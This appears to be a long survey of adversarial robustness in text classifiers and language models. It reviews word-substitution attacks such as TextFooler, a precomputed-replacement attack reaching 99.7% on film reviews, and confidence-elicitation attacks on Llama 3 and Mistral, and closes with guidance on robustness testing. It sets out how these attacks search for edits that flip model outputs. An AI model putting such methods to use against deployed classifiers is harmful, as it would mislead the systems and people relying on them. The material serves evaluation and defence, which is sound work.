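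In these tests, long texts were about as likely as short ones to keep their original sentiment after an attack. Five people rated the sentiment of each text in a sample of successful attacks, and their median rating matched the original label for 52.4% of the IMDB reviews and 50.7% of the SST-2 sentences. In one sentence, an attack had changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic". A neutral median counted as a mismatch, which is a fairly strict standard. Even so, many of the apparent successes on both datasets may not have been classifier errors.

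### TextFooler's results by dataset

TextFooler's original results, from 2019, show that redundancy helps little when the attack's search has no limit. Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives BERT's accuracy before and after the attack. The number of words changed is an estimate based on the average text length and the average share of words changed.

| Dataset | Task | Average length | BERT's accuracy | Words changed |
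|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | sentiment | 20 words | 86.0 to 11.5 | 16.7%, about 3 |
| AG News | topic | 43 words | 94.2 to 12.5 | 22.0%, about 9 |
| Yelp | sentiment | 152 words | 97.0 to 6.6 | 13.9%, about 21 |
| IMDB | sentiment | 215 words | 90.9 to 13.6 | 6.1%, about 13 |

BERT lost between 85% and 93% of its accuracy on each of the four datasets, and its losses were not clearly smaller on long texts or on topic classification. Two older networks did worse, with accuracy falling below 4% on all four. One of them, a convolutional network, got every IMDB review wrong after the attack changed 3.5% of the words, or seven words in a 200-word review.

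Two people labelled 100 of the altered short film reviews, and their labels matched those of the original reviews 92% of the time. Nobody checked the labels for AG News, Yelp or IMDB. Later results from Asthana and colleagues, whose attacks included TextFooler, are a reason not to assume that the labels on the long reviews held equally well.

### Why a search defeats redundancy

The tasks differed much more when Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's ranking with a random choice of which words to change. BERT then lost 14% of its accuracy on AG News, 21% on the short film reviews and 34% on the inference dataset SNLI. With the ranking, it lost 87%, 87% and 96%. Topic classification held up better when the words were chosen at random, but the ranking removed nearly all of that advantage. The random version still picked each replacement by its effect on the classifier, so it was not fully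 random.

Edits made to fool one classifier can also be nearly harmless to another. BERT classified 90.2% of IMDB reviews correctly after TextFooler had altered them to fool the convolutional network, almost the same as its score on unaltered reviews. On SNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% on unaltered pairs to 67.7% on pairs altered to fool a different network. BERT and the convolutional network probably relied on different words in the long IMDB reviews, so changing the words that mattered to the convolutional network left BERT with plenty of evidence.

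This protection fails if the attacker designs the edits to transfer. The method in *SEP-Attack* (2026) does this, and it succeeded on 97.9% of IMDB reviews against a BERT model with a defence called SHIELD.

A search like TextFooler's stops as soon as the label flips, so it probably leaves the altered text close to the point where the label would change again. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, found signs of this instability in film reviews, Yelp reviews and AG News items. They hid one word at a time and measured how far the model's internal representation of the text moved. It moved nearly twice as far in attacked texts as in originals, even when they chose the words at random. The attack seems to have left the whole text with less redundancy, although the random choices must sometimes have hit altered words.

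### A 99.7% success rate on film reviews

If long reviews are safe mainly because they are expensive to search, an attacker can do most of the searching in advance. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, built an attack on this idea. They first ran a modified TextFooler on IMDB reviews containing 200 common words and recorded which replacements helped to flip a label. One was "brainy" for "brilliant". They then scored each replacement:

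score = drop in the model's confidence + estimated local influence + share of past uses that flipped a label − loss of similarity in meaning

The attack adjusts these scores as it processes more reviews. It keeps separate lists for positive and negative reviews, because a swap that makes praise look negative seldom works in reverse. Given a new review, it applies the highest-scoring replacements until the label flips or it has tried 30. It then undoes any unnecessary replacements.

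The target was a BERT model fine-tuned on 1,000 IMDB reviews. After 2,000 practice attacks, the method flipped 99.7% of the model's labels, with an average of 27 queries and 5.35% of the words changed, or about 12 words in a review of average length. Without the practice attacks, it still succeeded 98.5% of the time. PSO, which had succeeded on only 27% of IMDB reviews under the 500-query limit, succeeded on every review here but needed over 100,000 queries for each. Replacements collected from BERT also worked against a convolutional and a recurrent network, with success rates of 98.5% and 99.1%.

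Five native English speakers, all English teachers, classified 100 altered texts as positive or negative, and on average they gave 95.6 of them the original label. If the same proportion holds for every successful attack, the classifier made a real error on about 95% of the reviews. The changes harmed the wording more than the sentiment. The teachers rated similarity to the original at 3.6 out of 5 and often called the altered texts "clunky" or "unnatural".

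That result is far better than the 52.4% of IMDB labels that stayed the same in TCAB. The TCAB figure pools many attacks, and its raters could choose a neutral score, whereas the teachers had to choose positive or negative. BERT may also have been unusually easy to attack here, since it was trained on 1,000 reviews and IMDB offers 25,000. TextFooler succeeded against it 99% of the time, compared with 85% in 2019, although Enhos and colleagues also let TextFooler use looser synonyms. The attack is strong evidence that redundancy does not make a sentiment classifier safe, but the rate may differ for a better-trained model.

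### What "not" does to a review and to a news story

Adding "not" to a review can reverse its sentiment, but a report that a central bank did *not* raise interest rates still belongs under Business. Sentiment can also depend on a single clause. In "The cast is excellent and the sets are beautiful, but I left after an hour", the last clause makes the review negative despite two favourable cues.

TextFooler's results provide some evidence that cues to a topic are also more plentiful than cues to an opinion. The attack changed a larger share of the words in AG News items than in reviews for all three classifiers that Jin and colleagues tested. For BERT, the share was 22.0% in AG News items, 16.7% in short film reviews and 13.9% in Yelp reviews. Length alone can't explain this, because AG News items are longer than the film reviews but shorter than the Yelp reviews. The extra edits did not leave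 BERT any more accurate after the attack, but they made the attack more conspicuous.

Synonym attacks hardly test negation, since they leave words like "not" alone, but people who write their own examples can use it freely. Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked workers on Dynabench to write such examples for *DynaSent*. Each worker saw a sentence from a Yelp review and could rewrite it to make a RoBERTa model choose the wrong label from positive, negative and neutral. Five other people then labelled the result. Workers could change the sentence's meaning completely, so these were new test items more than label-preserving edits.

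The workers fooled the model about 19% of the time. Many reported an opinion and then denied it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". "This concept is really cool in name only" also misled the model, which labelled it positive. In both sentences, the favourable word is easy to find, but the model missed how the rest of the sentence cancels it. Other workers mixed praise with criticism, which was a less convincing way to fool the model because it had no label for mixed sentiment.

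RoBERTa scored 33.3 on the finished test set, the level of chance, but Potts and colleagues selected the test sentences to produce that score, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails. A more useful figure is the 56.8 scored by an earlier RoBERTa model, which the workers had not been trying to fool. That model scored 72.2 on film review sentences and 79.7 on Yelp reviews. People scored about 90 on the test set, and at least four of the five people labeling a sentence had to agree before it could be included, so most of the model's errors were probably real.

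Potts and colleagues found many hard sentences without asking anyone to write them. In the first round, they searched for sentences that their model labelled positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews, and used these for half of their sample. People's majority label differed from the model's on 47% of the whole sample. A five-star review can complain about slow service and still be clearly favourable. A classifier given only the complaint lacks the favourable sentences that would outweigh it, so a single sentence offers much less protection against error than a full review.

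### Large language models on both tasks

The most direct comparison on large language models found topic classification less robust than sentiment classification, the reverse of what we would expect if topic cues are more plentiful. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) attacked the instruction-following versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which had no special training for either task. Many commercial models return only text, so an attacker can't see the probabilities that TextFooler relies on. The new attack instead prompts the model to rate its confidence from "Lowest" to "Highest" and estimates a probability from the answers. It tries synonyms for up to five randomly chosen words and keeps any that lower the estimate.

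| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | SST-2, sentiment | 90.6 to 72.7 | 19.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | AG News, topic | 61.6 to 43.1 | 30.7% |
| Mistral 7B | SST-2, sentiment | 87.9 to 71.8 | 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B | AG News, topic | 66.0 to 40.8 | 38.3% |

Two older attacks that also searched for effective replacements, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, succeeded more often on AG News too, against both models. This is surprising because changing five words alters about a quarter of a 20-word review but only a ninth of an average AG News item, so the news item should have kept more of the evidence of its topic.

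Low accuracy before the attack is a likely reason it succeeded more often on topic than on sentiment. Llama and Mistral labelled only about two-thirds of the unaltered news items correctly, while BERT, after training on the task, scored 94.2%. If a model rates Business and Science/Technology as almost equally likely, a few synonyms may be enough to change its label. Llama lost almost the same number of points on both tasks, 18 on SST-2 and 19 on AG News, so the attack's higher success rate on topic came almost entirely from Llama having fewer correct answers to start with. Mistral lost more on AG News than on SST-2 both in points, 25 against 16, and as a share of its initially correct answers.

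The low starting scores may partly reflect the prompt, which asked for 20 guesses and then a confidence level for each. In *SEP-Attack*, a Llama 3 model of the same size got 81.6% of AG News items right and Mistral got 75.0%. In the same paper, an attack called HAWR had nearly equal success rates against Mistral on AG News (20.4%) and Yelp reviews (22.3%).

Formento and colleagues relied on an automatic measure of similarity and did not ask people to confirm the labels. In one review, the attack changed "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama switched from positive to negative. "Refreshingly" was the clearest praise in the sentence, and "blithely" is hardly praise. A similar swap in a news item would be less likely to change its topic, so a human check might widen the gap between the tasks.

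For these small open models, topic classification is no more robust than sentiment classification and may be less robust. The older fine-tuned classifiers handled randomly placed edits better on topic than on sentiment, but their performance fell by about the same amount on both tasks when the edits targeted selected words.

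## Whether task difficulty explains the differences

Llama 3 and Mistral were less accurate on news topics than on film reviews before any attack, and attacks made a larger share of their correct answers wrong on news topics. Robustness may therefore depend mainly on how well a model does a task rather than on the kind of task. If so, paraphrase detection and question answering looked fragile because models were still poor at them, and the gap should close as models improve. Llama 3's similar results on PAWS and ordinary Quora questions fit this explanation.

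### Nine models and 24 versions of each prompt

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that models become consistent on a task once they can do it well. They tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets. The models averaged 97% accuracy on IMDB reviews, 92% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about passages), 76% on MMLU (general knowledge), 73% on RewardBench (choosing the better chatbot answer), 61% on the harder MMLU-Pro and 45% on GPQA (graduate-level science).

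Each model answered each item 24 times, once for every combination of these settings:

- two wordings of the prompt template
- two or four worked examples
- no noise, spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, or a random string added at both ends
- a temperature of 0.2 or 0.6, which controls how much randomness goes into the answer

A model counted as consistent on an item only if it gave the same answer all 24 times, right or wrong. Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and each extra point of accuracy went with about 1.05 extra points of consistency. On IMDB, where accuracy ranged from 95% to 97%, the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews.

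Accuracy did not fully explain consistency. Two versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss were within a point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, but the larger was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%.

### How much of the link is built in

Some correlation between accuracy and consistency is unavoidable, because a model that always gives the right answer always gives the same answer. At 99% accuracy, 100 items answered 24 times each produce only 24 errors, so at least 76 items have no errors. The number of possible answers also affects consistency. An IMDB item has only one wrong answer, but on a four-option MMLU question a model can switch between three wrong answers, and each switch counts as inconsistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also calculated accuracy and consistency from the same 24 runs, so an unstable item can lower both.

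To allow for this, they calculated how often a model would be right in all 24 runs if each answer were an independent draw:

chance of 24 correct answers = accuracy²⁴

| Accuracy | Chance of being right all 24 times |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 95.5% | 33% |
| 97% | 48% |
| 99% | 79% |

If errors were scattered at random, the models' accuracy on IMDB would produce consistency of 33% to 54%. Actual consistency was higher by an average of 43 points on IMDB and 63 points on BoolQ. High accuracy with randomly scattered errors therefore can't explain the results.

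But the baseline also assumes that all items are equally hard. Suppose a model always gets 94 clear reviews right and guesses at random on six ambiguous ones. Its accuracy is about 97% and its consistency 94%, which is 46 points above the baseline. The model would be just as inconsistent on those six reviews if it saw the same prompt 24 times. The 46-point gap shows that errors cluster on certain items, but not that mastering a task protects a model from changes to its prompt. Repeating the same prompt would show how much inconsistency the changes had added.

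A model can also be consistently wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reanalysed ToRR, a collection of ten datasets about tables, and found a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness across datasets. But within one of them, FinQA, the most robust of 14 models was an 8-billion-parameter Llama that got 4% of answers right. ToRR measures how much an item's score varies, so an item that a model always fails counts as perfectly robust. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found a related problem when models repeated the same tasks. On the hardest questions, models that behaved consistently had sometimes settled on a wrong answer, although this pattern disappeared under more lenient marking.

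Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, avoided much of the built-in link by defining an item's difficulty as the share of other models that got it wrong. They then gave the model under study seven versions of the item, including a reworded question and a Chinese translation, and counted how many pairs of answers disagreed.

Disagreement rose with difficulty on two sets of mathematics problems, with rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.53. Among problems that the model had originally solved, the correlations were still 0.55 and 0.42. So even when a model's first answer is right, that answer is less stable on harder problems. The correlation was also positive on SQuAD, although only three models were tested. These results support the mastery explanation within a dataset, but they don't compare different kinds of task.

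### Mastery under a stronger attack

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their conclusions to light changes that preserve meaning, and say that strong attacks might give different results. They reworded the template around a review but did not replace the reviewer's words. TextFooler does replace those words, and it greatly reduced BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews, even though that accuracy was high before the attack.

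An easier task can be more vulnerable to attack. In *SEP-Attack*, three language models were more accurate on Yelp reviews than on AG News before the attack, but the attack succeeded far more often on the reviews.

| Model | Yelp accuracy | Yelp attack success | AG News accuracy | AG News attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.2% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 38.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 93.6% | 72.9% | 75.0% | 41.6% |
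| GPT-3.5 | 95.0% | 64.4% | 82.4% | 32.3% |

Against Llama, the weaker HAWR attack succeeded on 12.2% of Yelp reviews and 18.8% of AG News items, as expected if greater mastery of a task protects against attacks. But the stronger attack succeeded more often on reviews than on news. The reviews are much longer, which gives a thorough search more words to try changing, so these results don't isolate the effect of the task either.

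A high score can also exaggerate mastery, as BERT's did on ordinary Quora pairs, which rarely required it to use word order.

### The same edits on different tasks

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) found in *FLUKE* that the order of tasks, ranked by how much edits hurt them, changes with the kind of edit. If the differences depended only on a single level of difficulty for each task, the order should stay the same. In the revised version of the paper, they applied 17 kinds of edit to four classification tasks, with about 100 edited texts for each kind and task. GPT-4o wrote the edits. People then rejected faulty ones and labelled the edited texts without seeing the original labels.

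This second step allows the score to take account of edits that change the correct answer:

U = (100 / N) × sum of |mᵢ − oᵢ| over all N texts

Here oᵢ is 1 if the model is right on the original text and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ is the same for the edited text, scored against the edited text's correct answer. A model with a U of 0 is right on the same items before and after the edit. If an edit turns six right answers wrong and two wrong answers right out of 100, U is 8, although accuracy falls by only four points.

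The table gives average U for eight models on three of the tasks. Named-entity recognition means marking the names of people, places and other things, and coreference resolution means identifying whom a pronoun refers to.

| Edit | Sentiment | Named entities | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 17 kinds | 5.6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Misspelled words | 2.1 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Changed capital letters | 2.5 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
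| Names and terms from other regions | 6.0 | 25.8 | 8.2 |
| Active voice changed to passive | 6.8 | 7.7 | 26.2 |
| Negation | 19.1 | 7.4 | 24.4 |
| An added word or phrase of opinion | 14.1 | 5.4 | 6.6 |

Sentiment has the lowest average, as both the mastery explanation and the original hypothesis predict. But named-entity recognition is more fragile than coreference when names change, and much less fragile when a sentence becomes passive. No single level of difficulty for each task can explain both results. More likely, the edits disturb different cues. Capital letters help identify names, while the passive voice changes the order of a pronoun's possible referents.

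Not all of these changes were failures. Models often identified the regional names more easily than the original ones, and U counts the resulting corrections as instability. Negation changed the correct label for about half of the sentiment and coreference items, so it also tests undersensitivity. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues could not observe undersensitivity because none of their configurations was meant to change the correct answer.

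The fourth task, detecting contradictions in dialogue, most resembles paraphrase detection because it compares what speakers have said. Its average U was 7.8, slightly above the average for sentiment, and negation raised it to 30.0.

The averages still can't show how much the kind of task matters, because U itself depends on accuracy. For example, if a model's answers before and after an edit were independent, U would be 9.5 at 95% accuracy and 42 at 70%. Named-entity recognition is also scored with partial credit, so one missed name in a sentence may count for less than a wrong answer on the other tasks.

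### Whether the differences shrink as models improve

Newer models were not consistently more stable across the tasks that Otmakhova and colleagues tested. The table gives average U for five of the eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which were trained to reason before answering.

| Model | Sentiment | Named entities | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.5 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
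| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.4 | 13.0 | 10.5 |

From BERT to GPT-5, the gap between coreference and sentiment shrank from 6.2 points to 4.1, but the gap between named entities and sentiment grew from 0.9 to 5.7. Some of the reasoning models' instability may be random, because they ran at a temperature of 1 and their answers could have changed even without an edit. The other large language models ran at a temperature of 0.

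Increasing model size helped more with some edits than others. On grade-school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1's average U fell from 10.8 at 8 billion parameters to 4.2 at 70 billion, then rose slightly to 5.5 at 405 billion. Between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, U fell from 10 to 2 for misspellings but only from 22 to 17 for negation. At 405 billion, U for negation rose to 18.

*Brittlebench* also found that the benefit depends on the edit. The table shows how many points models lost to the most damaging edit of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level edits include typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. Padding adds spaces, quotation marks or blank lines at both ends of the prompt.

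| Model | Accuracy before edits | Points lost, word-level | Share of score lost, word-level | Points lost, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 22% | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 11% | 6.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 12% | 7.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 9% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 13% | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 8% | 1.9 |

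Padding barely affected the two commercial models, both since superseded, but word-level edits lowered GPT-5's score by almost as many points as the smallest Llama's. As a share of the original score, every model above the smallest Llama lost much less than it did. The typos were a substantial change, since the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of being altered. Letting Claude write out its reasoning reduced its average loss under three word-level edits only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

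*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) likewise found no simple relationship between accuracy loss and a model's size or capability. Random word edits lowered accuracy by 7% for GPT-5-nano and 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters lost 10% and 13%.

The conclusion in *Brittlebench* is that average performance does not reveal a model's robustness, which appears to contradict Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. Part of the disagreement comes from the score. *Brittlebench* divides the variation in a model's right and wrong answers into two parts, one for stable differences between items and one for changes within an item when its prompt changes:

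brittleness = variance within items / total variance

Suppose a model always gets 90 of 100 items right and gets the other ten right half the time. Its accuracy is 95%, and its brittleness is 0.025 / 0.0475, or 53%. A weaker model might always get 60 items right, always get 30 wrong, and get the other ten right half the time. It has the same number of unstable items, but its brittleness is only 0.025 / 0.2275, or 11%. By this measure, a model can look more brittle as its accuracy rises, even if no more of its answers change.

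Changes to the prompt accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. *Brittlebench* attributes this to models having reached similar levels of competence. That explanation is less convincing for GPQA, where the nine models that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested averaged only 45%. Frequent guessing on hard questions could also make answers unstable.

These results show that some edits affect better models less, but not whether the gap in the original hypothesis is closing, because none of the tests compared sentiment and topic classification with paraphrase detection and span extraction.

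### Tasks matched on accuracy

To separate the effect of mastery from that of task type, researchers would need to compare tasks that a model does equally well, using the same edits. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) came close. Its smallest and largest Pythia models scored 98% to 99% on detecting spam and 99.5% on deciding whether two strings of text were identical. But the researchers varied the attack strength between tasks to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, so the results can't rank the tasks by vulnerability. Larger models resisted attacks better on IMDB but not reliably on spam, where accuracy was already very high.

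An experiment to test whether difficulty explains the differences should vary difficulty and the kind of edit separately. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) did this by editing models' written reasoning instead of the input. It compared grade-school mathematics with a harder task and measured how often an edit carried through to the final answer. The difference between the tasks was 60.6 points for altered numbers but 12.1 for altered text. The paper concludes that difficulty matters most, but these figures show that its effect can depend heavily on the kind of edit.

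A matched experiment could use the same texts for all four tasks, so that length and vocabulary would not differ between tasks. Given a hotel review, a model might judge whether the guest was satisfied, identify the main topic, decide whether a second sentence means the same as one in the review, and select the words that give the pool's closing time. People would do all four tasks on each edited review, and researchers would keep an edit only if it changed none of the four correct answers.

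Researchers would have to correct the scores for guessing before matching them across tasks. Accuracy of 90% on a balanced two-class task, accuracy of 85% on a four-class task, and about 80% exact match in span extraction are each 80% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Researchers could reach these levels by training the same model for different lengths of time, or they could use other models to select items of similar difficulty. If they selected only items that the tested model had answered correctly, they would include some lucky guesses, which might change anyway.

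The comparison should cover several levels of mastery, since two tasks might differ at 80% mastery but not at 95%. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applied a suitable method to more than 350 models. The method plots each model's score on ordinary data against its score on data from a different source, fits a trend line, and identifies models above it. The matched experiment would replace the scores on data from a different source with scores on edited texts and fit one line for each task.

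Researchers would test each model on both randomly chosen edits and edits found by searching for the most damaging ones, with the same pool of approved edits and the same number of attempts on every task. They would also rerun the unedited texts to measure how much the answers vary by chance. If mastery explains the differences, the four lines should roughly coincide for both kinds of edit. If paraphrase detection and question answering are inherently more fragile, their lines should stay below the other two at every level of mastery. If the order of the tasks changes with the edit, as it did for named entities and coreference, neither explanation is enough.

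The number of texts matters too. If edits break about 10% of correct answers, testing 100 texts per task can reliably detect only gaps of at least about 8 percentage points between two tasks, while testing 1,000 can detect gaps of about 3.

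## How to test robustness for a particular task

A company can test whether its own system is robust without settling why tasks differ. It needs to know which edits would make the system fail at its job, and those depend on the task. A test should therefore start from the task, not from a ready-made attack:

1. List what the system should ignore and what it must respond to.
2. Make edits of both kinds, changing one thing at a time.
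3. Have people answer the edited items without seeing the originals. If they agree on a new answer, correct the label. If they can't agree, drop the item.
4. Run the system on the original and edited items.
5. Report the results separately for each task and each kind of edit.

The third step matters because supposedly harmless edits often change the correct answer. It also helps to set a realistic target. Even on the automatically altered texts that Wang and colleagues kept for AdvGLUE, a randomly chosen annotator matched the majority on only 87% of the reviews and 89% of the question pairs, so a perfect score on such items is too much to expect.

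### CheckList's three test types

CheckList, which Gupta and colleagues ran on 19 models, helps with the first two steps. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents it as a grid. Each row is a skill, such as coping with typos, names, negation or the order of events, and each column is one of three types of test.

- A minimum functionality test is a set of short, simple items that all need the same skill. Templates can produce hundreds of them, such as "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the flight".
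- An invariance test makes a label-preserving edit and checks that the answer stays the same. It finds oversensitivity.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, two questions about the population of England stop being duplicates if "Turkey" replaces "England" in one of them. This kind of test can find undersensitivity.

The last two types work on unlabelled text because they compare a system's answers before and after an edit. However, a system can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice.

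Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT on all three tasks, using a larger version for reading comprehension. The table lists the failure rates on some of the tests.

| Test | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped (invariance) | 5.2% | 18.2% | 11.6% |
| Irrelevant text added (invariance) | 11.4% | not reported | 9.8% |
| Simple negation (minimum functionality) | 13.2% | 18.6% | 67.5% |
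| Order of events (minimum functionality) | 18.8% | 98.0% | 82.9% |

The typo test is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, and it fits the hypothesis. RoBERTa showed the same gap, with failure rates of 3.8% on sentiment and 12.0% on duplicate questions. The other rows are weaker evidence because the negation and time tests used different sentences for each task, and the researchers published a selection of tests with high failure rates. Sentiment models also had high failure rates when the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". BERT failed 84.8% of the time on these sentences, and three commercial sentiment services failed at least 90%.

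CheckList also helped a Microsoft team that already tested the company's sentiment service extensively. The team found many new faults in about five hours. In a separate study, 18 people had two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those who received the list of skills and the templates found an average of 6.2 faults they considered worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those who worked without help.

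### Contrast sets

Template sentences are easy to produce but may not resemble real input. Contrast sets avoid this problem because experts make them by editing real test items. Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5 on sets of this kind. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and built sets for ten datasets. In one passage, a secret agent has to stop a villain, "armed with spy gadgets". An expert changed this to "even though he is armed with spy gadgets", so the gadgets now belong to the villain. The experts worked without seeing a model's answers, to avoid building a test around one model's weaknesses.

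The main score is again consistency, the share of groups in which the model answers every item correctly. A group is an original item and its edited versions. If each group has one positive and one negative review, a model that always answers "positive" has an accuracy of 50% but a consistency of 0%. The table gives results for four of the ten datasets. Quoref is the closest to SQuAD because its answers are spans of the passage. None of the ten datasets covers paraphrase detection.

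| Dataset | Original score | Score on edited items | Edits per group | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, sentiment | 93.8 | 84.2 | 1.0 | 77.8% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 4.8 | 59.0% |
| Quoref, span extraction | 70.5 | 55.4 | 1.7 | 29.9% |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 1.5 | 39.0% |

Guessing inflates IMDB's consistency, since random answers would get both reviews in a group right 25% of the time. Correcting for this lowers it from 77.8% to about 70%, still far above Quoref's. But Gardner and colleagues warn against comparing the drops directly, because the models, datasets and edits all differ. People's scores also fell more on Quoref's edited items (95.2 to 88.4) than on IMDB's (94.3 to 93.9).

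For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits would take 17 to 50 hours. Recording the purpose of each edit lets testers compare scores across kinds of edit. On DROP, for example, the model scored 67.5 when edits added reasoning steps but only 47.3 when they changed the order of events. A contrast set can reveal faults but can't prove there are none, because no one can write every possible edit.

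### A support system with three functions

A maker of electric bicycles might use support software for three tasks. The software sends each customer message to Repairs, Delivery, Billing or Safety. It merges duplicate questions, so that the second customer receives the answer written for the first. It also answers questions by selecting text from the manual, such as the instruction to charge the City model's battery for four hours.

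| Function | Test | Edit | Correct result | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | invariance | "My brake lever snapped" becomes "My brkae lever snapped" | still Repairs | the repair is delayed |
| Routing | invariance | the customer's town changes from Leeds to Porto | same department | customers in some towns wait longer |
| Routing | directional | "The battery isn't charging" becomes "The battery is smoking" | Repairs becomes Safety | no one warns the customer about a fire |
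| Routing | directional | "Where is my refund?" becomes "Where is my bike?" | Billing becomes Delivery | staff have to forward the message |
| Merging | invariance | "front wheel" becomes "rear wheel" in both of two duplicate questions | still duplicates | staff answer the same question twice |
| Merging | invariance | the two questions swap places | same decision | merging depends on who wrote first |
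| Merging | directional | "front wheel" becomes "rear wheel" in only one duplicate question | no longer duplicates | the customer gets instructions for the wrong wheel |
| Merging | directional | "How do I store the battery?" becomes "How do I charge the battery?", which matches the other question | now duplicates | staff answer the same question twice |
| Manual | invariance | the manual gains a line saying that the Trail model's battery needs seven hours | still "four hours" for the City | the customer charges the battery for too long |
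| Manual | invariance | "How long does the City take to charge?" becomes "What is the City's charging time?" | still "four hours" | customers get different advice depending on their wording |
| Manual | directional | the manual's figure for the City changes to five hours | "five hours" | the customer gets an outdated figure |
| Manual | directional | the question asks about the Cargo model, which the manual doesn't cover | no answer | the customer follows advice for another model |

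Replacing "front" with "rear" changes the correct label for a pair of questions only if the replacement is made in just one of them. It wouldn't change the correct label for a message to be routed, because Repairs handles both wheels. The company therefore needs a separate list of edits for each function.

Failing to merge two duplicates wastes a few minutes of staff time, but wrongly merging two questions does more harm because it sends someone the wrong instructions. The company should therefore test near-duplicates heavily and set the software to leave doubtful pairs separate. It still needs both kinds of directional test for merging, because software that never merged anything would avoid sending wrong instructions but would be useless.

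### How many items to test

A score from a small test set may differ a lot from the system's true accuracy. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / number of items)

On AdvGLUE, RoBERTa got 57.1% of the 422 QQP test items right, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way, and 58.5% of the 1,420 SST-2 items, with a margin of 2.6 points. The gap between the two scores is 1.4 points, with a margin of 5.4, so they can't show which task was harder for RoBERTa.

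*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) used AdvGLUE's public development set because the test set is not public, so it had only 78 QQP items. For a score near 57%, that gives a margin of error of 11 points. Splitting the results by type of edit makes the samples even smaller. Only 17 of the QQP items come from BERT-ATTACK. If a model got ten of them right, a formula suited to small samples would put its true accuracy anywhere from 36% to 78%. Reducing the margin to 3 points at a similar score would take about 1,050 items for each task and type of edit being reported.

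A small test can miss rare but serious errors. If a system makes no errors on n items, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A system that correctly handles all 100 test messages about smoking batteries could therefore still miss about 3% of such messages in use.

Several edits of one item tell us less than the same number of edits of different items, because a model that fails on one edit of an item tends to fail on the others. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) allows for this by calculating confidence intervals from resampled groups, each containing an original question and its edited versions.

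### Fixed sets and adaptive attacks

A fixed test set gives every system the same items, so a company can use it to compare versions of its software over time. An adaptive attack such as TextFooler searches for edits that fool the system being tested. The two methods can give very different results, as they did when film reviews altered to fool another network barely affected BERT.

A fixed set can also favour one model over another. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, altered general-knowledge questions to mislead one of three open models. With ordinary attacks, the target's loss of accuracy was usually within about 5 points of the other models' losses. When the search for edits also required the other models to keep answering correctly, the attacks could change the models' ranking. Similarly, if the bicycle company built its test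 set from edits that fooled its current software, almost any replacement would look better.

The company can use a fixed set for routine checks and save adaptive attacks for functions that someone has a reason to manipulate. For example, a customer might learn which words send a message to Safety and use them to get a faster reply. Few people would gain from preventing two questions from being merged. To compare functions under an adaptive attack, the company should allow the same number of attempts on each.

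### Why one average misleads

The model with the highest average across tasks may not be the best one for a particular task. DeBERTa had the highest average on AdvGLUE, 60.9 to ALBERT's 59.2, but on sentiment it scored 57.9 to ALBERT's 66.8. The average covers five tasks, and a company that classifies reviews may never need three of them (MNLI, RTE and QNLI).

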